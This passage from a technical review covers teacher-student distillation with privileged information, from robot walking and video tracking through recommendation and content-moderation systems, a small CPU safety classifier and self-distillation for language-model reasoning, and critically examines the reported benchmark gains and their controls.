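Kumar and colleagues tested their student on a physical robot without further training after simulation. The robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and a dirt pile without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a hiking trail and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. The simulator had no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground. The developers ran these trials themselves, but the results are much better evidence of practical use than a simulator score. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Lee and colleagues as the closest earlier result for robust walking in the real world, and note that it relied on hand-designed leg movements and motor models.

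The two projects differ on whether a student should try to reconstruct the privileged information. Chen and colleagues also trained one network to predict the map from the camera image and another to drive by the predicted map. Together, the networks completed 32% of the routes, or 62% when steering errors were added to the training data. Slightly unfamiliar views produced wrong maps, which made the driving network fail. Özsüer, Akgün and Güney had a similar problem in the same simulator in *Privileged to Predicted* (2023). Their networks learned to predict the view from above using recorded data, but did not generalize when an agent was learning by driving, because the agent got into situations unlike those in the recordings.

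In RMA, the student reconstructs much less. The 8 numbers it estimates only need to produce the right movements, so it doesn't have to distinguish between two surfaces that require the same step. It also learns to estimate those numbers from its own walking, not from someone else's recordings. This makes the rule from the theory section more precise. The student has to recover how the privileged information affects the best action, and that effect may be far simpler than the information itself.

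Some of the imitation gap remains in both systems. The driving teacher's map can include a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and the walking teacher's inputs indicate that the ground is slippery before the robot steps on it. The success rates don't show how many failures this gap caused.

A more recent paper from a different group, *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), separates the value of information from other effects, although its system is a video tracker tested on recorded footage, not a robot. The tracker is shown an object in the first frame of a video, then follows it by comparing each new frame with four small pictures of the object. The first picture is accurate but goes out of date, and the tracker has to crop the later ones using its own guesses about where the object is.

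During training, annotators' boxes give the object's exact position in every frame. The teacher therefore receives two exact pictures that the student cannot have, one from the current frame and one from a later frame. Teacher and student have the same architecture and size, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. On a benchmark of long videos, scored by how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, the results out of 100 were:

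| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| No teacher | 73.0 |
| Teacher with the same kind of pictures as the student | 73.2 |
| Teacher with an exact picture from the current frame | 75.1 |
| Teacher with exact pictures from the current and a later frame | 75.4 |

The second row is the kind of control that Provodin and colleagues found missing in other work. A teacher without extra information added almost nothing, so the gain came from the information. But most of the information's value did not transfer to the student. A tracker that received the exact current picture while in use, which is impossible in practice, scored 88.2, a gain of 15.2 points. The student gained 2.4 points, about a sixth as much.

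What the student copied also mattered. When it imitated the teacher's predicted boxes it scored only 73.5, and the full gain required it to predict the teacher's internal representations of the frame. The training also gives each frame a weight,

$$w = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{u_t-u_s}{0.1}\right)\right)\sqrt{u_t},$$

where $u_t$ and $u_s$ are the overlaps of the teacher's and the student's boxes with the true box. If these are 0.64 and 0.59, the weight is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. If the student is already more accurate than the teacher, the weight is zero. With equal weights the score fell from 75.4 to 75.0.

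### Shopping and video platforms

Online platforms can test a student on real users. *Privileged Features Distillation at Taobao Recommendations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports such tests on the front page of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app. In privileged features distillation, the teacher receives both the ordinary and the privileged inputs. The labels are observed clicks and purchases, so these experiments don't address unverified labels.

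One of Xu and colleagues' models predicts whether a shopper who clicks on an item will buy it. The privileged information includes how long past shoppers stayed on the item's page after clicking, whether they read the comments, and whether they contacted the seller. None of this exists when the platform ranks the items. The teacher and student had the same network architecture. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a system on real traffic, the student increased the conversion metric by 2.3% over what the researchers call "a long period of time".

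Another model predicts clicks to narrow down about 100,000 candidate items within milliseconds. The privileged information includes how often the shopper has recently clicked on items in the same category. The platform has this information in time, but using it would mean running a slow network separately for every candidate. In a simulation on a personal computer, that took 90 seconds instead of 0.1. In the live test, the model increased clicks by 5.0%, and Alibaba put it into full use. However, this teacher also had a larger network, so the gain reflects both more information and more capacity.

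Offline tests separate the two. Each score below is the probability that the student ranks a random positive example, such as a clicked item, above a random negative one.

| Student's training | Clicks | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.6625 | 0.9040 |
| Larger teacher, ordinary inputs | 0.6704 | 0.9052 |
| Teacher with privileged inputs only | 0.6637 | 0.8965 |
| Teacher of the same size, all inputs | 0.6712 | 0.9084 |
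| Larger teacher, all inputs | 0.6745 | 0.9082 |

For clicks, capacity and information helped about equally, and the combination was better than either. For purchases, nearly all the gain came from information.

The purchase model did worse with a teacher given only privileged inputs than with no teacher, even though that teacher itself scored 0.965. Xu and colleagues explain that shoppers take longer to decide on expensive items but seldom buy them. Suppose people who stay on a page for five minutes buy 10% of the time overall but only 2% if the item is expensive. A teacher given the time but not the price predicts 10% whatever the price, so the student learns to overrate expensive items. The law of total expectation guarantees that a perfect teacher's predictions average out correctly only if the teacher also has the student's inputs. Raising this teacher's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered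 the student's score to 0.861.

These gains seem to conflict with the findings of Provodin and colleagues, who saw no benefit from a privileged teacher on shopping data. Xu and colleagues trained for only one pass through their data, so here too an ordinary model might catch up with longer training. The advantage grew from 0.0044 to 0.0053 when they used 60 days of training data instead of 30. Positive examples were also scarce despite the huge dataset, since only about 0.5% of clicks led to a purchase. For a platform that constantly retrains on new traffic, a benefit that appears within one pass may be enough.

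*Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (2022) reports further offline tests of the method. In every setting, the method did at least as well as the alternatives, which included training without a teacher and using a teacher that received only privileged or only ordinary inputs.

Xu and colleagues gave the teacher the same weight on every example. *CPFD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varies this weight in a system that classifies short videos at ByteDance, for example to detect inappropriate content. The student receives frames and text. The teacher also receives the outputs of older classifiers and signals such as user reports, which only arrive after people have watched the video. Producing these extra inputs takes on average about five times as much compute as running the student.

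The offline tests covered five tasks, each with 5 to 20 million videos labelled by people. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged videos that are correct) with recall (the share of target videos that the model finds). Compared with training without a teacher, uniform weighting improved the F1 score on all five tasks, by 0.6 to 6.8 points out of 100, but left the student 0.3 to 2.1 points behind the teacher.

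To close this gap, Shi and colleagues make the student imitate the teacher more closely on videos where the teacher's loss is low. In the simplest version, the teacher's weight is 0.9 if its loss is below a threshold and 0.1 otherwise. Confidence weighting improved on uniform weighting in four of the five tasks, by up to 3.5 points, and made no real difference in the fifth. The student outperformed its teacher in two tasks.

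Shi and colleagues then ran a five-day live test on one task, in which human reviewers checked the videos that each model flagged. The reviewers confirmed 19.8% of the flags from the model trained without a teacher, 26.9% with uniform distillation, and 28.0% with confidence weighting, the same rate as the teacher. They set the models to flag similar numbers of videos, so the higher rates did not come from flagging fewer. Most of the improvement came from distillation, and the weighting added about one percentage point. ByteDance has used the method in more than a dozen production models.

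The method's measure of the teacher's confidence is really a measure of its agreement with the recorded label, because the loss is computed against that label. This could do harm when many labels are unverified, since the method would reduce the teacher's weight in cases where the teacher could have corrected a wrong label. In the earlier example of the software company, the record wrongly lists a change as "clean" and the teacher gives a fault a probability of 0.9. The teacher's loss is then $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. If this is above the threshold, the teacher's weight drops to 0.1 and the student's target becomes $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, whereas a uniform weight of 0.7 would make it 0.63.

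### A safety filter for ordinary processors

Chatbot developers often use a guard model, a language model that checks whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy. Open guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds per request on an ordinary processor (CPU). In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller filters for CPUs. Their teacher has more capacity than these student models but no privileged information, since it reads the same prompts.

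The teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets as safe or as belonging to one of seven categories of harm. It was the best of the candidates tested, and limited hardware ruled out larger models. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the seven categories, was only 0.517, so the students learned from labels that were often wrong.

The 6,361 test prompts have labels from sources other than the teacher, mainly public benchmarks, so a student cannot score well merely by agreeing with the teacher. These labels are also imperfect, and da Cruz Filho and colleagues, who converted each benchmark's categories into their own seven, did not measure how well the resulting labels match human judgement. They also chose the teacher by its score on this test set, which may make the teacher look slightly better than it is.

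The next table gives each model's macro-F1 on a clean test set and on one with adversarial phrasing, the share of 600 harmless prompts it wrongly flagged, and its typical time per request on a desktop CPU.

| Model | Clean | Adversarial | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 8 billion parameters | 0.556 | 0.588 | 4.8% | not measured |
| Small language model, 500 million | 0.503 | 0.568 | 3.8% | 128 ms |
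| DistilBERT, 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| MiniLM, 22 million | 0.499 | 0.596 | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| Word and character counts | 0.529 | 0.533 | 25.2% | 1 ms |

The time for the small language model was measured on a compressed version, which scored lower on the clean set, at 0.467. DistilBERT matched the teacher on adversarial prompts, but its lead is within the margin of error. The simplest student scored highest of the students on the clean set but flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts, so the scores on harmful prompts alone would have been misleading.

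da Cruz Filho and colleagues highlight the small language model's low rate of false alarms. Its 3.8% is clearly better than the 11.5% of a smaller version of Llama Guard. Compared with the actual teacher, though, the difference is 23 false alarms against 29, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The students also missed many of the same kinds of harm as the teacher. If any flag counts as blocking a prompt, the teacher let 26% of harmful prompts through, the small language model 29% and DistilBERT 23%. Every model found only about one in seven cases of harmful advice across the full test set. da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, because models of very different sizes all failed on it. They may be right, but the students all learned from the same teacher's labels, so they would probably share its failure even if the category were well defined. The smaller Llama Guard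 also failed, but it comes from the same model family as the teacher. Retraining the students on human-checked labels for harmful advice would better test whether the definition is at fault.

The small language model also learned its teacher's tendency to give each harmful prompt a single label. The categories can overlap, but only 13 of the 25,997 harmful prompts in the commercially usable training data had two labels, and the student never gave more than one label to any prompt in the test set.

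The team did correct two kinds of error that they could recognise without checking each prompt. The teacher often failed to flag personal information, so the team added that label to 1,711 synthetic records that contained it by design. The teacher had also labelled some prompts safe in two collections made up entirely of harmful requests. The team relabelled about 150 of those prompts and dropped 90. In a test on a small network, these corrections made no clear difference to the scores, probably because they affected less than 3% of the training prompts. Removing the extra weight given to rare categories had a much larger effect, lowering the small network's macro-F1 on the clean set from 0.42 to 0.25.

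All of these results come from offline tests that used only English prompts. They show that a small filter running on an ordinary processor can come close to a large one, but not how it would perform with real users.

### Developers of language models

Companies that release language models also use distillation. In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores text that the student has written. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, credits this method with substantial gains in recent industry training, citing reports from the teams behind Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo in 2025 and GLM-5 in 2026. Developers' own reports are good evidence that they use distillation, but weaker evidence of how much it contributes, because a released model goes through many other training steps.

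Zhang also warns that a teacher from a different model can make the student worse if the two are poorly matched. One way to avoid this is self-distillation, in which the teacher's only advantage is privileged information such as a worked solution.

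## Language models: how a teacher that sees the answer trains one that does not

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. If the prompt contains a worked solution as well as the problem, the same model assigns different probabilities. On-policy self-distillation trains the model to assign, when it sees only the problem, the probabilities it would assign if it also saw the solution.

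The older methods of training a model to solve mathematics problems each have weaknesses. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate worked solutions, so it only practises continuing text that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own responses, but a verifier usually checks only the final answer. In the standard version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Every token in a response gets the same credit, and the model learns nothing from a group whose responses are all right or all wrong. On-policy distillation gives feedback on each token of the model's own response, but it usually requires a larger model as the teacher.

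Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, replaced the larger teacher with a copy of the student that can read the solution.

### One training step

One of their example problems asks for the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$. Training on it takes four steps:

1. The student receives only the problem and writes a response of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives the problem, the reference solution (the derivative is $6x+2$, so the answer is 14) and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It writes nothing. Instead it reads the student's response and computes, at each position, the probabilities it would give to the next token.
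3. A loss function compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's at each position.
4. An optimizer adjusts the student to reduce the loss. The teacher remains a copy of the model from before training.

The teacher therefore comments on the student's own text, including its mistakes, much as the privileged teacher in *Learning by Cheating* gave answers for situations the driving student had reached.

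For a response of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_v \min\!\left(p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)},\ \tau\right),$$

where $p_S(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$ at position $n$, given the problem and the response so far. The teacher's probability $p_T(v)$ also depends on the solution. Without the cap $\tau$, this is the forward KL, and its gradient with respect to the student's logit for a token is

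$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\propto p_S(v)-p_T(v).$$

The optimizer moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of any token that the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does.

Suppose the student has written "6x" and, to keep the example small, could continue with only four tokens. The correct one is "+".

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Term in the loss | Gradient without cap | Gradient with cap |
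|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.041 | −0.04 | −0.220 |
| − | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.064 | 0.16 | 0.100 |
| wait | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.040 | 0.13 | 0.085 |
| so | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.538 | −0.25 | 0.035 |

Without the cap, "so" gets the strongest upward push, though it has little to do with the mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found this imbalance in real responses. With their smallest model, divergence averaged 0.85 at stylistic words such as "wait" and "so", and 0.14 at mathematical words and symbols. They therefore capped each term in the loss, which prevented the small model's accuracy from collapsing during training.

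The last column uses a cap of 0.05, the value used in the implementation of *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026). Because the term for "so" exceeds the cap, it no longer pushes that token up, and "+" gets the strongest push. But the cap applies to filler words and mathematical symbols alike. If the student had given "+" a probability of only 0.30, its term would have been 0.48, and the cap would have removed the push towards the correct token. A capped token also becomes slightly less likely, because probability moves from it to the uncapped ones. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the cap.

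A version of the method that uses fewer computing resources considers only the token the student picked and gives it a reward of $\log p_T-\log p_S$. In the example, "so" would earn 1.79 and "−" would earn −1.61. Zhao and colleagues compared the two versions on a model with 4 billion parameters, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The model solved 84.1% of problems from one contest when trained with the full comparison and 82.1% when trained with the single-token version.

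In both versions, the update treats the sampled response as fixed. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that no gradient passes through the sampling. The student learns which tokens the teacher gives high probability at each position, but the loss does not measure whether an early token leads to a better continuation.

### Same capability, more information

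Self-distillation is a useful test of privileged information because the teacher and student start with identical parameters, so the teacher's advantage has to come from its prompt.

Besides the solution, Zhao and colleagues' teacher gets an extra instruction and runs in "thinking mode", in which the model reasons at length, while the student writes its training responses with that mode off. The ablations in the next section test how much the solution itself contributes. A more powerful model wrote the reference solutions, so although the teacher is no more capable than the student, it passes on information that took greater capability to produce.

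### Results on mathematics contests

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on problems from the public OpenThoughts collection. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American contest, and the 2025 HMMT, the Harvard–MIT contest. Self-distillation ran for 100 steps of 32 responses each. GRPO ran for up to 500 steps, with eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem. The table gives the average accuracy on the three contests, in per cent.

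| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Imitating the solutions | 35.8 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, best scores | 37.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Self-distillation, step 100 | 42.5 | 61.4 | 63.4 |
| Self-distillation, best scores | 43.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Imitating the solutions made all three models worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which led the models to reason for less time in the test. Self-distillation used the same solutions without making the models worse. The smallest model improved by 5.4 points, while the 4-billion-parameter model had gained only 0.2 points by step 100.

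The smallest model's often-quoted rise from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME 2025 was measured at step 50, and its accuracy had fallen to 41.1% by step 100. Zhao and colleagues warn that longer training can cause performance to collapse. With the largest model on HMMT, GRPO's best score was 46.7% and self-distillation's was 45.8%, although they describe self-distillation as matching or exceeding GRPO in every setting.

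The direction of the KL mattered a lot in their test on AIME 2025. With the reverse KL, the smallest model's score rose from 36.7% to only 37.5% at step 50, then fell to 35.0% at step 100. This was one model on one contest, and other researchers have had good results with the reverse KL.

Self-distillation needs far less generated text than GRPO, at most 1,024 tokens for each problem compared with 128,000. But running the teacher on that text also takes computation. Robert and Qader cite a measurement by Li, Hong and Lan in which a self-distillation step on an 8-billion-parameter model took 20.6 seconds, 1.8 times as long as the 11.2 seconds for a GRPO step with an equal budget. Any saving therefore has to come from shorter responses or fewer steps.

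### Error messages in place of solutions

Many programming tasks have no reference solution, but running a faulty program often produces an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a method that gives the teacher these messages.

In one demonstration, a model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its program included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The same model then acted as the teacher, with this comment in its prompt. It gave a lower probability to the part of the program that set the end of the range and left the probabilities of the rest largely unchanged. The teacher could locate the mistake even though the comment contained no corrected program.

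SDPO also puts a correct program in the teacher's prompt if the student has written one in another attempt at the same question. Because no stronger model is involved, SDPO tests the effect of the extra information more cleanly than Zhao and colleagues' method does. The basic loss is the reverse KL, though Hübotter and colleagues got more stable training from a symmetric mixture of forward and reverse KL.

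They also let the teacher change during training. When the teacher was always an exact copy of the current student, training eventually broke down and accuracy never exceeded 36.1%. Accuracy was 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 49.3% with a teacher that slowly followed the student.

The main test used 131 contest questions from the benchmark LiveCodeBench v6. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO, averaged over three training runs. Training used the same 131 questions with a random half of the tests, and the final score used all the tests, so the results don't measure performance on unfamiliar questions. The comparison between SDPO and GRPO is fair because both methods trained on the same questions. Hübotter and colleagues also compare these results with Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard, which is not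 a fair comparison.

Error messages explain only part of the gain. After 60 steps, students whose teachers saw only error messages reached 39.9%, those whose teachers saw only the student's own correct programs reached 42.6%, and those whose teachers saw both reached 48.3%. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered the score from 48.3% to 44.5%. Hübotter and colleagues explain that the attempt biased the teacher towards repeating it. Another possible reason, suggested by Feng and colleagues' bit-string proof, is that a teacher that has read the whole attempt can base its advice on tokens the student has yet to write.

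SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family. Small models may be unable to work out from an error message what to change. Yet Zhao and colleagues saw their largest gain in their smallest model. The worked solutions they used may be easier to learn from than error messages, and their larger models may have had less to learn from the training problems.

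When the only feedback is whether an answer is right or wrong, SDPO can still show the teacher the student's own correct responses. Hübotter and colleagues tried this on science questions with Olmo 3, a non-Qwen model. SDPO reached 80.0% in chemistry, compared with 57.5% for the better of two GRPO versions. In biology, SDPO reached 52.8%, below GRPO's 55.8%.

Tan and Hong also use the model's own successes, giving the teacher the shortest correct response to a problem and having it score the opening tokens of the longest wrong one. They add the resulting loss to GRPO. The method needs a verifier to tell correct responses from wrong ones, a kind of check covered in the section on unverified answers. *B-OPSD* (2026) instead gives the teacher the model's own brief of the problem. This requires no solution, but the brief does not guarantee that any step or answer is correct.

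### Learning from a model that hides its reasoning

Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models. A customer can see that such a model looked up a shopper's account and then retrieved an order, but not why. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) describes a way to train smaller models from the visible actions alone. Imitating these actions directly would teach a student to act without reasoning first, so the method shows them to the teacher, which writes its own reasoning.

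The privileged information is either the stronger model's full actions, only the names of the tools it used, or a hint that the smaller model wrote after reading a successful record.

In their main method, π-Distill, the teacher writes the responses, and the teacher and student share one set of parameters. The training objective is

$$J=\alpha J_T+(1-\alpha)J_S,\qquad J_T=\mathbb{E}_{p_T}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S).$$

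$R$ is the reward for completing the task. $J_T$ trains the teacher to earn rewards, with a penalty for diverging from what the student would do. $J_S$ trains the student on the teacher's rewarded responses, with a similar penalty. Suppose $\beta=0.05$ and the teacher can follow a strategy that earns 1 but diverges from the student by 8, or one that earns 0.8 and diverges by 1. Subtracting $\beta$ times the divergence from the reward gives scores of 0.60 and 0.75, so the teacher learns the second strategy, which the student has a better chance of copying.

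Penaloza and colleagues train the teacher because a small model may not be able to use the information without training. Adding it to the prompt sometimes made an untrained model worse. In those cases, training only the student ($\alpha=0$) usually went badly. With $\alpha=1$, the teacher sometimes learned to ignore the information. Training both equally was the most reliable.

They also tested a version of on-policy self-distillation in which the student writes the responses. The student earns the task reward minus a reverse-KL penalty for differing from the teacher. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' loss, this objective depends on whether the student succeeded.

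The actions came from DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its reasoning is public, so Penaloza and colleagues could compare their methods with training on the reasoning as well as the actions. They kept only successful records. The tests covered travel planning, with 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks, and simulated customer service for a shop, with 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over three runs.

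| Training | Travel | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Imitating actions, then reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| Imitating actions and reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation with reward | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, teacher and student trained equally | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 itself | 45.0 | 51.3 |

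π-Distill beat every method that used only the actions. It also scored higher than training on the full reasoning, but the lead of 1.5 points on shop tasks is smaller than the variation between runs. The gains were much less consistent in a model based on Llama. It failed every task before training, so Penaloza and colleagues first had it imitate DeepSeek's actions and reasoning. On-policy self-distillation then reached 14.5% on shop tasks, behind ordinary reinforcement learning at 16.3%.

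The teacher was no larger than the student, and the student did not receive DeepSeek's outputs as targets. But the teacher's prompt included actions from DeepSeek, a much more capable model. The experiment therefore shows that a student can learn from a stronger model through privileged information, not that it can learn without a stronger model.

### Reading the scores

An AIME contest has thirty questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Robert and Qader cite a study in which changing the random seed moved scores on such tests by up to 15 points. Zhao and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging twelve attempts at each question. Their score rose from 36.7% to 43.9%, or from 132 to 158 correct attempts out of 360.

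The best checkpoint (saved version of the model) on AIME 2025 scored 2.8 points higher than the last one, but selecting the highest score may explain the entire gap. With 360 attempts and an accuracy near 40%, random sampling gives each score a standard error of up to 2.6 points. If four checkpoints were equally good, the highest of their scores would overstate their true accuracy by up to 2.7 points on average.

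More attempts per question do not reduce the error that comes from having only thirty questions. If the true gain varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, this error alone would give the average gain a standard error of 3.7 points. The smallest model's gain on AIME 2025 at step 100 was only slightly more than that, at 4.4 points, but it also gained 5.7 points on AIME 2024 and 6.1 on HMMT, which makes it more likely that the improvement was real.

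The averages in Zhao and colleagues' table are also higher than any single checkpoint achieved, because they combine best scores from different checkpoints. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best scores on the three contests came from steps 25, 50 and 75, and they average 63.6%. The best average at any one checkpoint was 62.8%, almost the same as GRPO's 62.7%.

Some models' training data may have included the questions. Robert and Qader cite evidence that models could complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory. Memorization probably does not explain the smallest model's improvement, because that model improved about as much on the 2025 contests.

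Independent replication of Zhao and colleagues' results would help, but Tan and Hong's paper may not provide it. They report 65.6% for their method with the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.8 points above on-policy self-distillation and 1.6 above GRPO. Those differences imply baselines of 64.8% and 64.0%, which match Zhao and colleagues' best scores to the decimal, so Tan and Hong may have taken them from the earlier paper.

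Zhao and colleagues used only Qwen models. Robert and Qader cite studies in which even random rewards improved the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or Olmo models. A gain on Qwen could therefore come from how Alibaba trained the model rather than from the teacher's information. Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry result with Olmo is harder to explain this way, but it comes from a different method, and nobody has yet shown that the contest results hold outside the Qwen family.

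## Language models: tests of what the extra information contributes

In Zhao and colleagues' method, the teacher sees the worked solution and runs in thinking mode, while the student answers directly during training. Either advantage could have produced the gains in the previous section. Removing the solution while keeping everything else the same would separate their effects. Robert and Qader list four controls that a fair test needs, starting with one of this kind that uses empty or random privileged information. The others are an equal computing budget, a comparison of older and newer benchmarks, and a replication outside the Qwen family.

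### Removing the solution

In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 10,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 10,000 science problems. The students answered directly in both training and the main tests. The teacher ran with thinking mode on or off, and received the correct solution, the solution to a different problem, or no solution. The table gives average accuracy (%) on three contests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and on an easier set of 500 problems.

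| Teacher | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.3 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Thinking, correct solution | 36.1 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Thinking, no solution | 32.0 | 48.5 | 60.3 |
| Not thinking, correct solution | 24.4 | 37.3 | 59.5 |
| Not thinking, another problem's solution | 34.3 | 44.5 | 67.6 |

With a thinking teacher, the largest model gained about 25 points without a solution, slightly more than with one. The solution helped the smaller models by 9 and 4 points. It gave no clear benefit on the science problems at any model size, and the smallest model did better on all three science tests without it. Each figure comes from a single training run.

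The large gains mostly disappear when the models are allowed to think during the test. Training mainly taught the student to solve problems without thinking mode that it could already solve with it. On the three contests, the 8-billion-parameter student improved from 19% to about 50% with thinking mode off. With thinking mode on, the untrained model already scored 62.5%, and the students scored 64.5% when trained with the solution and 64.4% when trained without it.

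The last two rows are harder to interpret. The wrong solution gave better results than the correct one at every size, but Shrestha and Tessier used a very small cap in the loss for these runs, $10^{-7}$ instead of 0.06. A cap this small removes the upward push on nearly every token that the teacher prefers, according to the formula in the previous section. In that section's four-token example, the update would raise the wrong token "−" and lower the correct "+". A student trained this way does not simply move towards its teacher, so a worse reference might not make the student worse. The tests of these students also used a setting that discourages repetition, which was not used for the untrained model.

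### Splitting the teacher's signal

Shrestha and Tessier also measured how much of the signal came from the solution. For any token, let $T$ be the teacher's probability with the solution, $N$ the same teacher's probability without it, and $S$ the student's. Then

$$\log\frac{T}{S}=\log\frac{T}{N}+\log\frac{N}{S}.$$

If these probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the total signal is 1.10, with 0.18 from the solution and 0.92 from the teacher's thinking mode. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the solution contributed about 46% of the signal on mathematics and 39% on science at the start of training. The solution changed the teacher's predictions but did not improve the student's scores.

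They then computed the cosine between each part and the change in the student's predictions during training. The cosine is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. On mathematics, it was 0.60 for the part due to thinking mode and 0.38 for the part due to the solution.

Most of the match behind the 0.38 cosine reflected a general change in how the student wrote, not the content of a particular solution. Recalculating the teacher's signal with a different problem and its solution lowered the cosine by only about 0.05. A closer match also did not reliably mean a better student. The match that depended on the correct solution was strongest in the smallest model on science, where the student did better without the solution.

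### Six versions of the same solution

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, kept Zhao and colleagues' original setup, in which the student answers directly during training but thinks during the test. For each of 5,319 problems, they wrote six versions of the reference that ended with the same answer, ranging from the answer alone (13 tokens on average) to a complete reasoning trace (4,916 tokens).

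The table shows how many points the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained over the untrained model. The first column gives the gain on held-out problems from the same collection after 100 steps, and the second gives the average gain on the three contests after 50 steps.

| What the teacher sees besides the problem | Same collection | Contests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.7 | 4.1 |
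| The correct answer | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| The complete reasoning trace | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Zhao and colleagues reported a gain of 5.4 points for the same model on these contests after 100 steps. Training with a teacher that had no solution gave a gain of 4.1 points after 50 steps, so most of the published gain probably did not depend on the solution.

The polished solution added 1.3 points to what the teacher achieved without a reference on the first set of problems, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for having tested six versions. The evidence was stronger in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model outside the Qwen family, where the complete trace added 2.0 points after 50 steps. By step 100, all the SmolLM3 students had fallen below the untrained model, but the one whose teacher saw the trace had fallen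 least.

The gains were largest on problems that the untrained Qwen3 model never solved in four direct attempts. With thinking mode on, it solved these problems 62% of the time, which again suggests that training made existing abilities easier to use. The content of the reference still mattered somewhat. Replacing it with equally long text about another problem, including that problem's answer, lowered scores by about 2 points in two comparisons, each based on one training run.

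### From a teacher that can solve the problem to a student that cannot

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, an audit from Meta and the University of California, Los Angeles, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) looked for the point at which the benefit of giving the teacher the solution is lost. They first checked that the teacher could use the solution, testing it on problems that the model had failed in all 12 attempts and on partly written answers that already contained an error. The next table gives the teacher's success rates, in per cent, and shows how giving the teacher the solution affected the student.

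| | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems, without the solution | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Hard problems, with the solution | 40.5 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| Recovery from an error, without the solution | 48.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Recovery from an error, with the solution | 74.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Change in the student's score from adding the solution, in points | −1.4 | −15.2 | −8.6 |

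The last row shows results after 100 training steps for students that had a thinking teacher and answered directly in both training and tests. It averages three training runs and five contests. The difference for the smallest model could be due to chance. At step 20, the solution had added between 1 and 2 points, so its effect later reversed.

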